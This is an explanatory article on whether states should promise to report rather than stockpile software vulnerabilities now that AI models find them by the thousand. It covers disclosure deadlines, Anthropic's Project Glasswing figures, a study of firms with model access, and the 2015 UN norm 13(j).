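# International commitments to disclose rather than stockpile software vulnerabilities found by AI

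## Software vulnerabilities and the choice between reporting and keeping them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program, or in the hardware beneath it, that lets someone make the system do what its owner does not want. Every large program has some. Companies, hobbyists, criminals and governments all look for them. Whoever finds one can either keep it secret and use it or tell the maker, who can then repair it. Governments have reasons to do either. Their hospitals, power companies and ministries run the same software as everyone else and are safer when makers repair it. Their intelligence agencies, armed forces and police use unrepaired flaws to get into the computers of adversaries and suspects.

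In international commitments to disclose vulnerabilities, states promise to report software flaws so they can be fixed, either always or in most cases. A weak commitment has existed since 2015, when a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. Proposals for stronger commitments followed in 2026, after AI systems had begun to find flaws by the thousand. Judging these proposals requires knowing what happens to a flaw from its discovery until every user of the software is safe, which an invented example can show.

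### A flaw that someone reports

Suppose a company sells a program, Gatehouse, that hospital and town-council staff use to log in to the office network from home. The program reserves memory for a 256-character user name but never checks the length of the name it receives. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, so anyone on the internet who chooses the extra characters carefully can make the machine run commands without a password. The flaw has been in the product for six years, and anyone who found it in that time could have used it, quite possibly without leaving a trace.

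Suppose a researcher finds the flaw. At this point it is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of and has not patched. The researcher writes a short program that sends the overlong name and takes control of a test machine. This program is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause an effect. A flaw does no harm until someone develops an exploit for it, which used to take skilled people days or weeks.

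In the usual process, described in *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herpig, 2024), the finder next reports the flaw privately to the maker, either directly or through a coordinator, often a national computer emergency team. The maker confirms the flaw, identifies the affected products, writes a patch, warns other firms that build on the same code, and publishes the patch with an advisory. Most flaws also receive a number in an international list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

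Say the maker of Gatehouse receives the report on day 0 and publishes a patch on day 47. For those 47 days, every customer is open to attack by anyone else who has found the flaw. How much that matters depends on whether attackers use the flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examined some 177,000 vulnerabilities published since January 2024 and found that attackers had used only about 1% of them within two or three months of publication. But *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that among flaws attackers did use, the first attack came on average a week before the patch.

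Releasing a patch creates a new danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what the change was for. In Gatehouse, they would find one added line that checks the length of the user name, which would show them exactly where the flaw was. Security people call a flaw an N-day when it is public but some machines still lack the fix. Writing an exploit from a patch used to be slow. Of 25 N-days that Mandiant studied in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit, according to *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own tests, run at the AI company Anthropic on recent patches for the Firefox browser and for Windows, the strongest model cut the work to hours. An attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but writing the exploit was the step that needed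 the scarcest skill.

Customers install updates slowly, and a flaw is fixed for a user only when the user has installed the update, as Willis (2025) of Google's security team Project Zero points out. If the faulty code were in a component that the maker of Gatehouse takes from another firm, customers would first have to wait for the component's fix to be added to Gatehouse. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, and fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack. A Gatehouse customer who worked at the median pace from the day of the patch would finish on about day 90. Others would never finish, for example because the program runs on a device that a technician has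 to visit, or because nobody remembers that it is there.

### How long the maker gets

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix, then publishing. People in the field have mostly argued over how much time to allow. In the older practice, the maker decided. Project Zero's researchers, who look for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, had worked that way for more than a decade before the team existed. Google Project Zero (2019) recalls that under this practice many fixes took over six months and some never came.

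The team therefore set a deadline of 90 days, which Mosk describes as common practice among researchers. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if the maker releases a patch within the 90 days, the technical details are held back for another 30 so that users have time to install it. Gatehouse's patch came out on day 47, so the details would come out on day 77, about two weeks before the median customer has finished installing it. If no patch is ready by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the maker can promise one within another 14 days. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the deadline is 7 days.

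Google Project Zero has had to defend publishing flaws that have no patch, a practice that looks reckless. Part of its defence is that it rarely has to do so. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reported flaws in time, and one company's responses had become 40% faster over seven years. Project Zero also argues that a published flaw is usually one link in a chain, and that anyone able to build the remaining links could have found a flaw of their own. This argument was reasonable when building those links took substantial resources, but it is harder to make now, given what Xiao and colleagues found.

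A 90-day wait is also reasonably safe only if there is little rediscovery, meaning that few other people independently find the same flaw in the meantime. Project Zero has long said that rediscovery happens often enough to justify deadlines. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* presents a stronger version of this point from Himanshu Anand, an analyst at the internet company Cloudflare. In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let people complete purchases in an online shop for nothing, and learned that ten others had reported it within six weeks. If that many honest people had found it, Anand asked, how many had found it and kept quiet? In another of Anand's cases, a researcher had agreed to five days of secrecy with the distributors of the Linux operating system, but within hours other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it.

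These examples come from one practitioner, and a fault that makes a shop give its goods away is probably easier to catch than a memory error in Gatehouse. Anand still wants shorter deadlines. Google Project Zero has so far kept its 90-day deadline. Its *Reporting Transparency* list, as updated in early November 2026, gives flaws reported to Apple on 30 October a deadline of 28 January 2027.

### The same flaw in a government's hands

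If the finder on day 0 works for an intelligence agency instead, the agency writes the same exploit and tells nobody outside the government. Its analysts can then enter any network that has Gatehouse at its edge. They might read a foreign ministry's mail or track the orders of a company that supplies a weapons programme. A military command might want the same access to shut something down at the start of a war. Where the law allows it, police use such flaws to search suspects' computers.

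Each of these uses affects only a few targets, but keeping the flaw secret leaves far more organizations exposed. Every hospital and town council with Gatehouse, in the agency's own country and abroad, still runs the faulty version, and no patch is coming. The agency could quietly protect a few government networks, but it could not warn the hospitals without revealing the flaw.

When the researcher reported the flaw, a customer who patched at the median speed was safe after about three months. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, customers stay exposed until the agency decides to report it, someone else finds and reports it, or the maker happens to remove it while rewriting that part of Gatehouse for another reason. In the meantime, a target may notice the intrusion, capture the exploit, study it and use it against others. A thief or an insider may also steal the agency's copy.

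Stockpiling means that a government keeps vulnerabilities unreported so that it can use them. Mostly critics use the term; Herpig notes that Egypt and Pakistan have used it in this sense in the UN debate. Governments that admit to the practice prefer to talk about their equities process, a procedure that weighs reporting a vulnerability against keeping it. "Equities" are the interests of the agencies involved, such as one that wants to intercept communications and one that has to protect hospitals. The choice is sometimes easy, as in Herpig's example of a flaw in software that criminals wrote themselves and use only for ransomware attacks, which lock up a victim's files for payment. Reporting that flaw would help the criminals improve their software.

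The argument for keeping Gatehouse secret depends on a judgement known as NOBUS ("nobody but us"), which holds that only one's own agency can find or use a given flaw. If that is true of Gatehouse, keeping quiet does the hospitals no harm as long as the agency guards its copy. Reporting might even leave them worse off for a while, since attackers could use the patch to locate the flaw while slow customers still ran the old version. If the judgement is wrong and a rival service has already found the flaw, the agency is leaving its own country's hospitals open to that rival to keep a tool the rival also has. The agency usually cannot tell which is the case, because a rival with the same flaw keeps quiet too. Much of the dispute over government stockpiles is therefore about how likely rediscovery is.

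### What a promise between states can bind them to

Whether an international commitment would change the agency's decision depends a good deal on the form of the commitment.

Voluntary norms are the least binding kind of commitment. Herpig describes the UN's norms for conduct in cyberspace as shared expectations about what states should and should not do, which are voluntary and have no legal force. An agency that keeps the Gatehouse flaw despite such a norm breaks no law, but if other governments find out, they can criticise the state and quote the text it accepted.

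A treaty creates a legal obligation only for the states that join it. If a treaty required states to report every flaw within, say, 30 days, a member state that kept Gatehouse to itself beyond that deadline would be breaching international law. The other parties could demand that it stop, and could take proportionate countermeasures if it did not. But a treaty does not automatically provide a way to detect breaches. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Gatehouse would be much easier to hide than a germ-weapons plant because it could be recorded in a few lines of notes.

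A political pledge is a public statement by a government of what it will or will not do. It needs no ratification, so a government can make one quickly and a successor can drop it just as quickly. The penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. But a pledge can be much more exact than a norm. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, and other governments then made the same promise. Anyone with a good radar can check whether they are keeping it, because such a test leaves debris in orbit. An agency that keeps a software vulnerability secret leaves no such visible evidence.

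A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of miscalculation. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which states on both sides of the Cold War agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops but remained free to hold them. For software flaws, a government might publish the rules of its equities process, name an office that takes reports from abroad, or give a rival the details of some flaws in programs that both countries use. It could do all of this and still keep Gatehouse. Such a measure succeeds if the rival finds the government's behaviour easier to predict, and the number of flaws fixed is secondary.

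The forms can overlap. In 2021, a later group of UN experts wrote guidance on the 2015 norm and referred states to earlier UN recommendations on confidence-building to help them carry out the norm.

When states agreed to that norm in 2015, finding a serious flaw took skilled people a long time, and the supply of such people limited how many flaws any government could hold. AI has loosened that limit. Mosk estimates that large US firms with early access to an Anthropic model that finds flaws more than doubled the number they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. A government agency with a comparable model could search the same software for its own purposes. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues in an abstract reprinted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) that AI is changing the balance between finding flaws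 and fixing them, and that the tension between governments' offensive and defensive interests is growing with it. A reporting rule that once applied to a small number of flaws found slowly by hand would now apply to however many an agency's models find in a week. States would give up far more by accepting it than they would have in 2015, and software users everywhere would have far more to gain, provided that makers could write the patches and users would install them.

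## Project Glasswing: reporting flaws that AI finds by the thousand

Project Glasswing is a public test of whether software makers can repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic began it in April 2026, giving a limited group of organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software, and the open-source software they depend on, for vulnerabilities. Anthropic knows of thousands of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, as an intelligence agency with a good model would. Unlike the agency, it doesn't need exploits for spying. It has promised to report the flaws, so its record gives some idea of what would happen if a government made the same promise.

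### What Anthropic set up

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train specifically to find flaws. Given access to a program and a short instruction, it reads the code, identifies possible flaws, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit. When it announced the project on 7 April, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

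An attacker could use the same skill, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Its terms already barred Chinese and Russian firms. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it merged the project with a scheme for vetted security professionals, creating three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

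At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic relaxed this rule in May. Quartz (2026) reports that partners may now share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow the usual standards of responsible disclosure.

Partners mostly look for flaws in products they can repair themselves. Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The maintainers of these projects are often volunteers. Anthropic cannot repair the projects by itself, so it has to report the flaws it finds and wait for the maintainers to fix them.

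### From a suspected flaw to a report

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability the model produces, before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the fault, decides whether it is real, grades its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some candidates to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

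Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out what happens next. The company labels each report as the product of AI and, where it can, attaches a draft patch. Before sending a large batch to one project, it tries to agree on a pace that the maintainers can sustain. If they dispute how severe a flaw is, it generally accepts their view. Each report also starts a clock, and Anthropic has decided to shorten most of the deadlines for reports it sends from 1 January 2027:

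| | Reports sent before 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline for flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Time before Anthropic takes an unanswered report to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

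Maintainers who are making progress on a fix can get another 14 days, and Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the main reason for the change is that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company reports seeing more of this rediscovery but gives no figure.

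Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Until a flaw's deadline passes, the ledger identifies it only by a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash appeared. A government could use the same method to prove that it had logged a flaw by a certain day without revealing the flaw, but this would not cover flaws it never logged.

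### Reports and repairs, May to November

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first detailed figures on 22 May. By then the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic had by its own estimate reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

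Summaries of the update disagree about how many flaws Anthropic had reported and how many had been patched. One likely cause is that Anthropic published two sets of totals. Its new dashboard counted flaws of every severity, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied that count to a security mailing list, giving 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects and 97 flaws patched. The update also mentions more than 10,000 high or critical flaws found by the partners, but Anthropic gave only a few examples because most were still unpatched.

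One of the open-source flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that let an attacker forge the certificates that a browser uses to recognise a genuine website, so a fake bank site would have looked real. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains allows a comparison with early November:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
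|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100 a month. The number waiting for a patch tripled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

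Patching did not speed up when the search for flaws did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patches and 26,153 candidates on the dashboard around the start of September. This implies a rate of about 100 patches a month before then, and the rate stayed about the same afterward, while new candidates rose from roughly 1,000 a month to more than 5,000.

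Findings also wait at two earlier stages, before they reach maintainers. By November, about 28,000 candidates had neither been reviewed by an outside firm nor been sent directly to a maintainer. Of the 6,009 findings that the firms had confirmed, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, but the company acknowledges that many are confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report.

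There are probably fewer dangerous flaws than the backlog suggests. Anthropic sent out 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check, and some of those will be false alarms. Even a confirmed flaw may be in code that an attacker can hardly reach, so maintainers may reasonably leave it alone. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory. In May, most reports were still well within the 90 days, but that no longer explains the backlog. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 970 of those flaws would still have been unpatched in November, more than five months later.

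### Doubts about the figures

The security writer Bruce Schneier found the May update suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that software makers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Independent tests make that last claim hard to defend. In a US government test of writing exploits, which Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's best model of the time and 38.1 for the best model Anthropic had released to the public. The test measures exploitation more than discovery, but the UK's AI Security Institute also found Mythos Preview well ahead of earlier models on expert-level hacking exercises.

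Schneier's unease about the data has held up better. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, could not reconcile the dashboard, which counted 421 patched flaws, with the ledger, which counted only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data, so it has some interest in finding fault, but Anthropic's later corrections also support Schneier's unease. Three of Anthropic's totals, including the number of flaws reported, were lower in November than in October because the company had found that many of its reports were duplicates.

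Garrity also found 18 flaws that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A finder that waits for reviewers to clear a queue will have more such cases, and in the meantime it cannot know whether anyone else who found the flaw is a maintainer or an attacker.

### Why repair is slow

Maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send fewer reports. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. According to Anthropic, high- and critical-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that were patched.

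Organisations fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code and have paid staff to do the work. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model. Anthropic says those companies were faster because they were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteers.

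The industry has started to commit people and money to helping the volunteers. On 25 June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical open-source projects (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). By early November, this had not visibly increased the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard.

Meanwhile, the shorter deadlines will put maintainers under more pressure. Anthropic admits that some of its reports of high-severity and critical flaws have passed even the 90-day limit without publication. It is giving those maintainers 30 more days and will start publishing on 1 January 2027. If maintainers keep fixing about 100 flaws a month, many flaws will become public without a patch. Anthropic accepts this risk because it thinks attackers will find the flaws anyway. Whether the risk is justified depends on how often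 others rediscover the same flaws, and Anthropic has not published the figures needed to judge this.

### What happened to the firms with access

The dashboard covers open-source projects. For the partners' own products, the best evidence is Mosk's November 2026 study, which uses public records of disclosed vulnerabilities. The treated group is 13 large US firms: the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms that never had access. The study also compares the treated group with 26 large firms from outside China that had no access at launch, and separately with a handful of Russian firms.

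Mosk counts the vulnerabilities published in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, and asks whether the count rose more after April at the firms with access than at the others. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is a firm's count for the month. The firm effect absorbs permanent differences, such as Microsoft having more products than a small router maker. The month effect absorbs anything that moved all the firms together. What remains, β, is the effect of access, provided the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

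The estimate for β is 0.784, which corresponds to an increase of about 120%. Before the launch, the firms with access each published about 29 vulnerabilities a month, so the effect is about 36 more per firm each month. Flaws with a high potential for damage rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The median time between reserving a flaw's public number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Releasing old flaws would have lengthened that time, so the firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32.

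Several checks support a large effect. When Mosk pretends the launch happened a year earlier, the effect disappears. Limiting the comparison to 27 named Chinese technology firms, which are more like the US ones, still shows an increase of about 90%. The comparison with the 26 other large firms shows a smaller increase of about 40% (β = 0.339), which is only borderline significant by the usual test. That comparison has to stop in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June, and the effect seems to have grown over the summer. But many of the 26 could also use good American models that Chinese firms could not, so 40% may be closer to what Mythos Preview itself added in those first two months.

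Outside researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to companies, also changed where they looked. After the launch, those who had worked only on the code of firms that had the model reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Some of the benefit therefore reached firms that never had the model, although Mosk cautions that part of the 57% drop may continue an earlier trend.

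Mosk finds no sign that the firms with access have become slower to fix flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The study measures how long vendors took to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them on. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's dashboard, because the study covers only flaws already fixed and published. The partners found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in roughly the first month, while the study implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. These companies could have a long queue of unfixed flaws that the study would not detect.

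Mosk also found that, relative to the Chinese firms, the share of the treated firms' vulnerabilities that attackers used within a month of publication fell by about two thirds, from a starting level of 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month across the 13 firms, counting attacks within three months of publication, while the total number of published flaws rose. Attackers were therefore not using the extra flaws. Some of these might have become useful to attackers later, in which case fixing them would have prevented attacks, but six months of data cannot show this. Exploitation is also so rare that the study can rule out a doubling of attacks, but not increases much smaller than that.

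The whole study also has other limits. Anthropic chose the firms, Chinese companies publish under different legal rules, and a count of published flaws does not measure how many remain. Mosk also cannot observe whether users installed the patches.

### Discovery and attack across all software

Beyond these firms, discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities rose in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, attributes part of the rise to AI. Mascellino (2026) reports its figures in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 18 a month, up from 10.5 in 2025.

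Zero-days account for a small part of that rise, going from eight to 11 a month, though August alone had 22. Most of the growth was in N-days, and Google suspects that attackers are using AI to turn patches and demonstration code into exploits. In one case, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within a week. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI.

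Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thinks AI found allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other vulnerabilities. Google attributes much of the difference in risk to people tending to point their AI agents at important systems. It also thinks public records undercount the flaws AI finds, and it treats confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early sign because there are too few to establish a trend.

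These figures are compatible with Mosk's, because Google counts attacks on everyone's software without a comparison group, while Mosk tests whether one group of firms did worse than others. Together they suggest that finding more flaws has not so far led to more attacks on the firms that found them, but that the days just after disclosure have become more dangerous for anyone slow to install a patch. It therefore matters more who learns of a flaw before the public does.

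### OpenAI's plan for the worst flaws

OpenAI proposed an answer in October 2026, after spending two months dealing with flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported a second flaw as well as the one Calif had found, which is a clear case of rediscovery.

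*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the proposal's five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and write a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws nearby. Next, a few organisations get an early warning so they can prepare. For example, a hosting company might test a temporary defence, or a distributor might adapt the patch to an older version. The third stage involves governments, which in the PHP case meant the White House's AI task force, two US cybersecurity offices and some foreign partners. Maintainers then tell more companies, and after the patch is released, everyone involved helps users install it.

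Early access depends on an organisation's role in protecting others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only as much detail as its task requires, which for some tasks includes a working exploit. If the flaw leaks or attackers begin to use it, the group revises the timetable.

This procedure is far too laborious for 5,000 flaws. OpenAI intends it for the few that affect many products at once. For those, it probably works better than a fixed deadline, because the people who can protect the most users start first. The main weakness is that anyone who learns of a flaw before it is patched could exploit it or let it leak, and some of the governments told at the third stage may have intelligence agencies that want to use it. OpenAI has left several questions open, including how long the secrecy should last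 and how to weigh early warning against the risk of leaks.

### Order and timing in a promise between states

Suppose a government promised to report every flaw within 30 days of finding it, and one of its agencies then used an AI model to find 3,000 in open-source software. The agency could keep the promise by sending 3,000 messages. If maintainers kept patching about 100 flaws a month, the last patch would arrive two and a half years later. Until then, hundreds of volunteers would have descriptions of working attacks in their inboxes, which are presumably easier to break into than the agency's own network. Reporting a flaw early when it is near the end of that queue therefore adds some risk of a leak without speeding up the repair.

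Keeping all 3,000 secret would be worse if other people's models are finding the same flaws. A sensible commitment would set the order in which flaws are reported. A flaw like the one in Gatehouse, which lets anyone on the internet into a hospital's network, should go to the software's maker the same day. A crash in a little-used image converter can wait until its maintainer has time. The Mozilla case suggests that repair also depends heavily on who does the work, so a government serious about fixing flaws would send tested patches with its reports, or pay people to write them. For most governments, this would cost little compared with what they spend on finding flaws to exploit.

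Letting a government pace its reports creates a problem that Anthropic mostly does not have. Outsiders cannot tell whether an agency is waiting its turn to report a flaw or stockpiling it. The agency could put Gatehouse at the back of the queue, cite the burden on maintainers, and use the flaw to read a foreign ministry's mail for a year. States could agree not to use flaws that are waiting in the queue, but outsiders could not check whether they complied. Outsiders could check a maximum waiting time if governments published a hash of each flaw on the day they logged it, but this would not catch an agency that never logged Gatehouse.

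## The 2015 UN norm on reporting vulnerabilities and the pledges that followed

All UN members have accepted only one commitment on reporting vulnerabilities, a single sentence that sets no deadline, logging rule or order of priority. It comes from the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which experts from 20 countries agreed by consensus in June. Experts from China, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, whose governments have some of the world's most capable hacking agencies, helped to write the report. The General Assembly welcomed it without a vote and called on every member state to be guided by it.

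Paragraph 13 of the 2015 UN report lists eleven voluntary norms, lettered (a) to (k). Most deal with attacks, critical infrastructure and cooperation between governments, while norm 13(j) deals with vulnerabilities.

### The wording of norm 13(j)

Under the norm, states should "encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and "share associated information on available ...". ICT, short for information and communications technologies, is the UN's usual term for computers, networks and the software that runs on them. The norm's purpose is to "limit and possibly eliminate potential threats" to these technologies and the infrastructure that depends on them.

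"States" means whole governments, including their intelligence agencies. But the verb is "encourage", and people normally encourage someone else. The experts probably had in mind the researchers who find flaws and the companies that receive the reports. A government can encourage them by promising not to prosecute researchers who act in good faith, by running an office that passes reports to the companies, or by paying rewards. In a study of the norm, Herpig points out that it covers the reporting of flaws that someone has already found. Paying people to look for new ones may, strictly speaking, fall outside it.

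Neither the experts nor the working group that followed them defined "responsible". Security researchers had argued over the word for years, because it implies that anyone who publishes before the maker is ready has behaved badly. Herpig therefore reads "responsible reporting" as coordinated disclosure, a well-established practice whose name doesn't imply that judgement. A researcher who tells the maker of Gatehouse privately and waits for the patch clearly qualifies. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether Google's Project Zero qualifies when it publishes an unpatched flaw 90 days after reporting it.

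Under the norm, the only thing a state has to do itself is share information about remedies. A remedy can be a patch or a stopgap, such as switching off the faulty feature until a patch arrives, though Herpig found that governments discussing the norm had not addressed whether stopgaps count. The remedy also has to be "available", so for Gatehouse the state has nothing to share until the maker publishes its patch on day 47. After that, the state complies by passing the advisory to its own hospitals and to emergency teams abroad. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November 2026 had no patch, so this part of the norm would hardly apply to them for now.

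### Flaws that a government finds itself

If an intelligence agency found the Gatehouse flaw and kept it, its government would not be departing from the wording of norm 13(j). The norm has no rule for flaws that a state finds or buys, and it does not bar stockpiling. It also does not specify who should receive a report, so a government could order companies to report flaws to a ministry, which might use them before a patch exists, and still claim to be encouraging reporting.

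The experts used a much weaker verb for reporting vulnerabilities than for some other conduct. Under norm 13(k), a state should not harm another state's computer emergency teams, and under norm 13(f), it should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of its legal obligations. The experts also stated in paragraph 10 that the norms do not "limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law". No treaty forbids a government from keeping a software flaw secret. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying either, although states disagree about whether particular intrusions violate sovereignty. An agency's lawyers could defend keeping Gatehouse by citing paragraph 10 alone.

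The opposing argument is that keeping Gatehouse secret goes against the norm's purpose, because it leaves in place the kind of threat the norm is supposed to limit, and no remedy can become available while the maker doesn't know about the flaw. Herpig interprets "encourage" broadly enough to include an equities process, and even penalties for government bodies that are slow to report flaws.

That would be good policy, but it is hard to read the text that way. In the same report, the experts noted that a number of states were developing digital capabilities for military purposes, and they did not recommend a ban on developing them. Such programmes need unreported flaws. If the experts had meant norm 13(j) to cut off the supply of those flaws, they would surely have said so, and it is hard to imagine all 20 of them agreeing. Even Herpig's list of steps for governments puts an equities process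 in the second tier, among the things they "could" do once the basics are in place.

The report's chapter on confidence-building measures comes closer to addressing vulnerabilities that governments find themselves. In it, the experts suggested that states might voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities in ICT products. A state that did so would still decide which ones to share, with whom and when.

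### Malicious tools and hidden functions

Norm 13(i), which comes just before the reporting norm, may at first seem to cover stockpiling. Under it, states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain, meaning the many firms whose parts and code go into a finished product. They should also try to prevent the "proliferation" of malicious tools and techniques and the use of "harmful hidden functions".

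A hidden function is one that someone deliberately puts into a product, such as a secret password that opens every copy. The Gatehouse flaw was an oversight, so it was not a hidden function. The agency's exploit is arguably a malicious tool, but the agency would call it a lawful one, and proliferation means the spread of tools to new users. If the agency sold its exploit to another government or lost it to thieves, other states would have grounds for complaint under norm 13(i). An agency that finds a flaw, tells nobody and guards its exploit well can reasonably claim that neither norm covers its conduct.

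Some governments have nevertheless brought hidden functions into the discussion of norm 13(j). Herpig's list includes Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela, along with France and the UK, which seem to see the issue as mainly one for the private sector. Russia has argued strongly against building undeclared capabilities into products. Yet hackers linked to Russia put malicious code into an update of M.E.Doc, an accounting program, and into SolarWinds Orion, which companies and government departments use to manage their networks. Herpig cites this as an example of a government proposing a restraint that it does not intend to observe, in the hope of constraining its rivals.

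A state can also propose limits that would not affect it. Herpig imagines Costa Rica, which has no armed forces, calling for curbs on the trade in vulnerabilities for military use. Costa Rica would give up nothing, while the United States would have to either accept a real loss or admit that it was unwilling to. Speeches at the UN are therefore a poor guide to what governments do with the vulnerabilities they hold.

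### What governments did before and after 2015

What governments have done at home is somewhat better evidence. These are some of the measures that Herpig records:

| Year | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The United States sets up its equities process |
| 2012 | South Korea's cybersecurity agency begins paying rewards for reported flaws |
| 2013 | The Netherlands adopts a civilian policy on coordinated disclosure |
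| **2015** | **UN experts agree norm 13(j)** |
| 2016 | The US military opens a programme for receiving reports |
| 2018 | The UK opens a reporting service and Singapore a reward programme |
| 2020 | Germany's armed forces open a programme for receiving reports |
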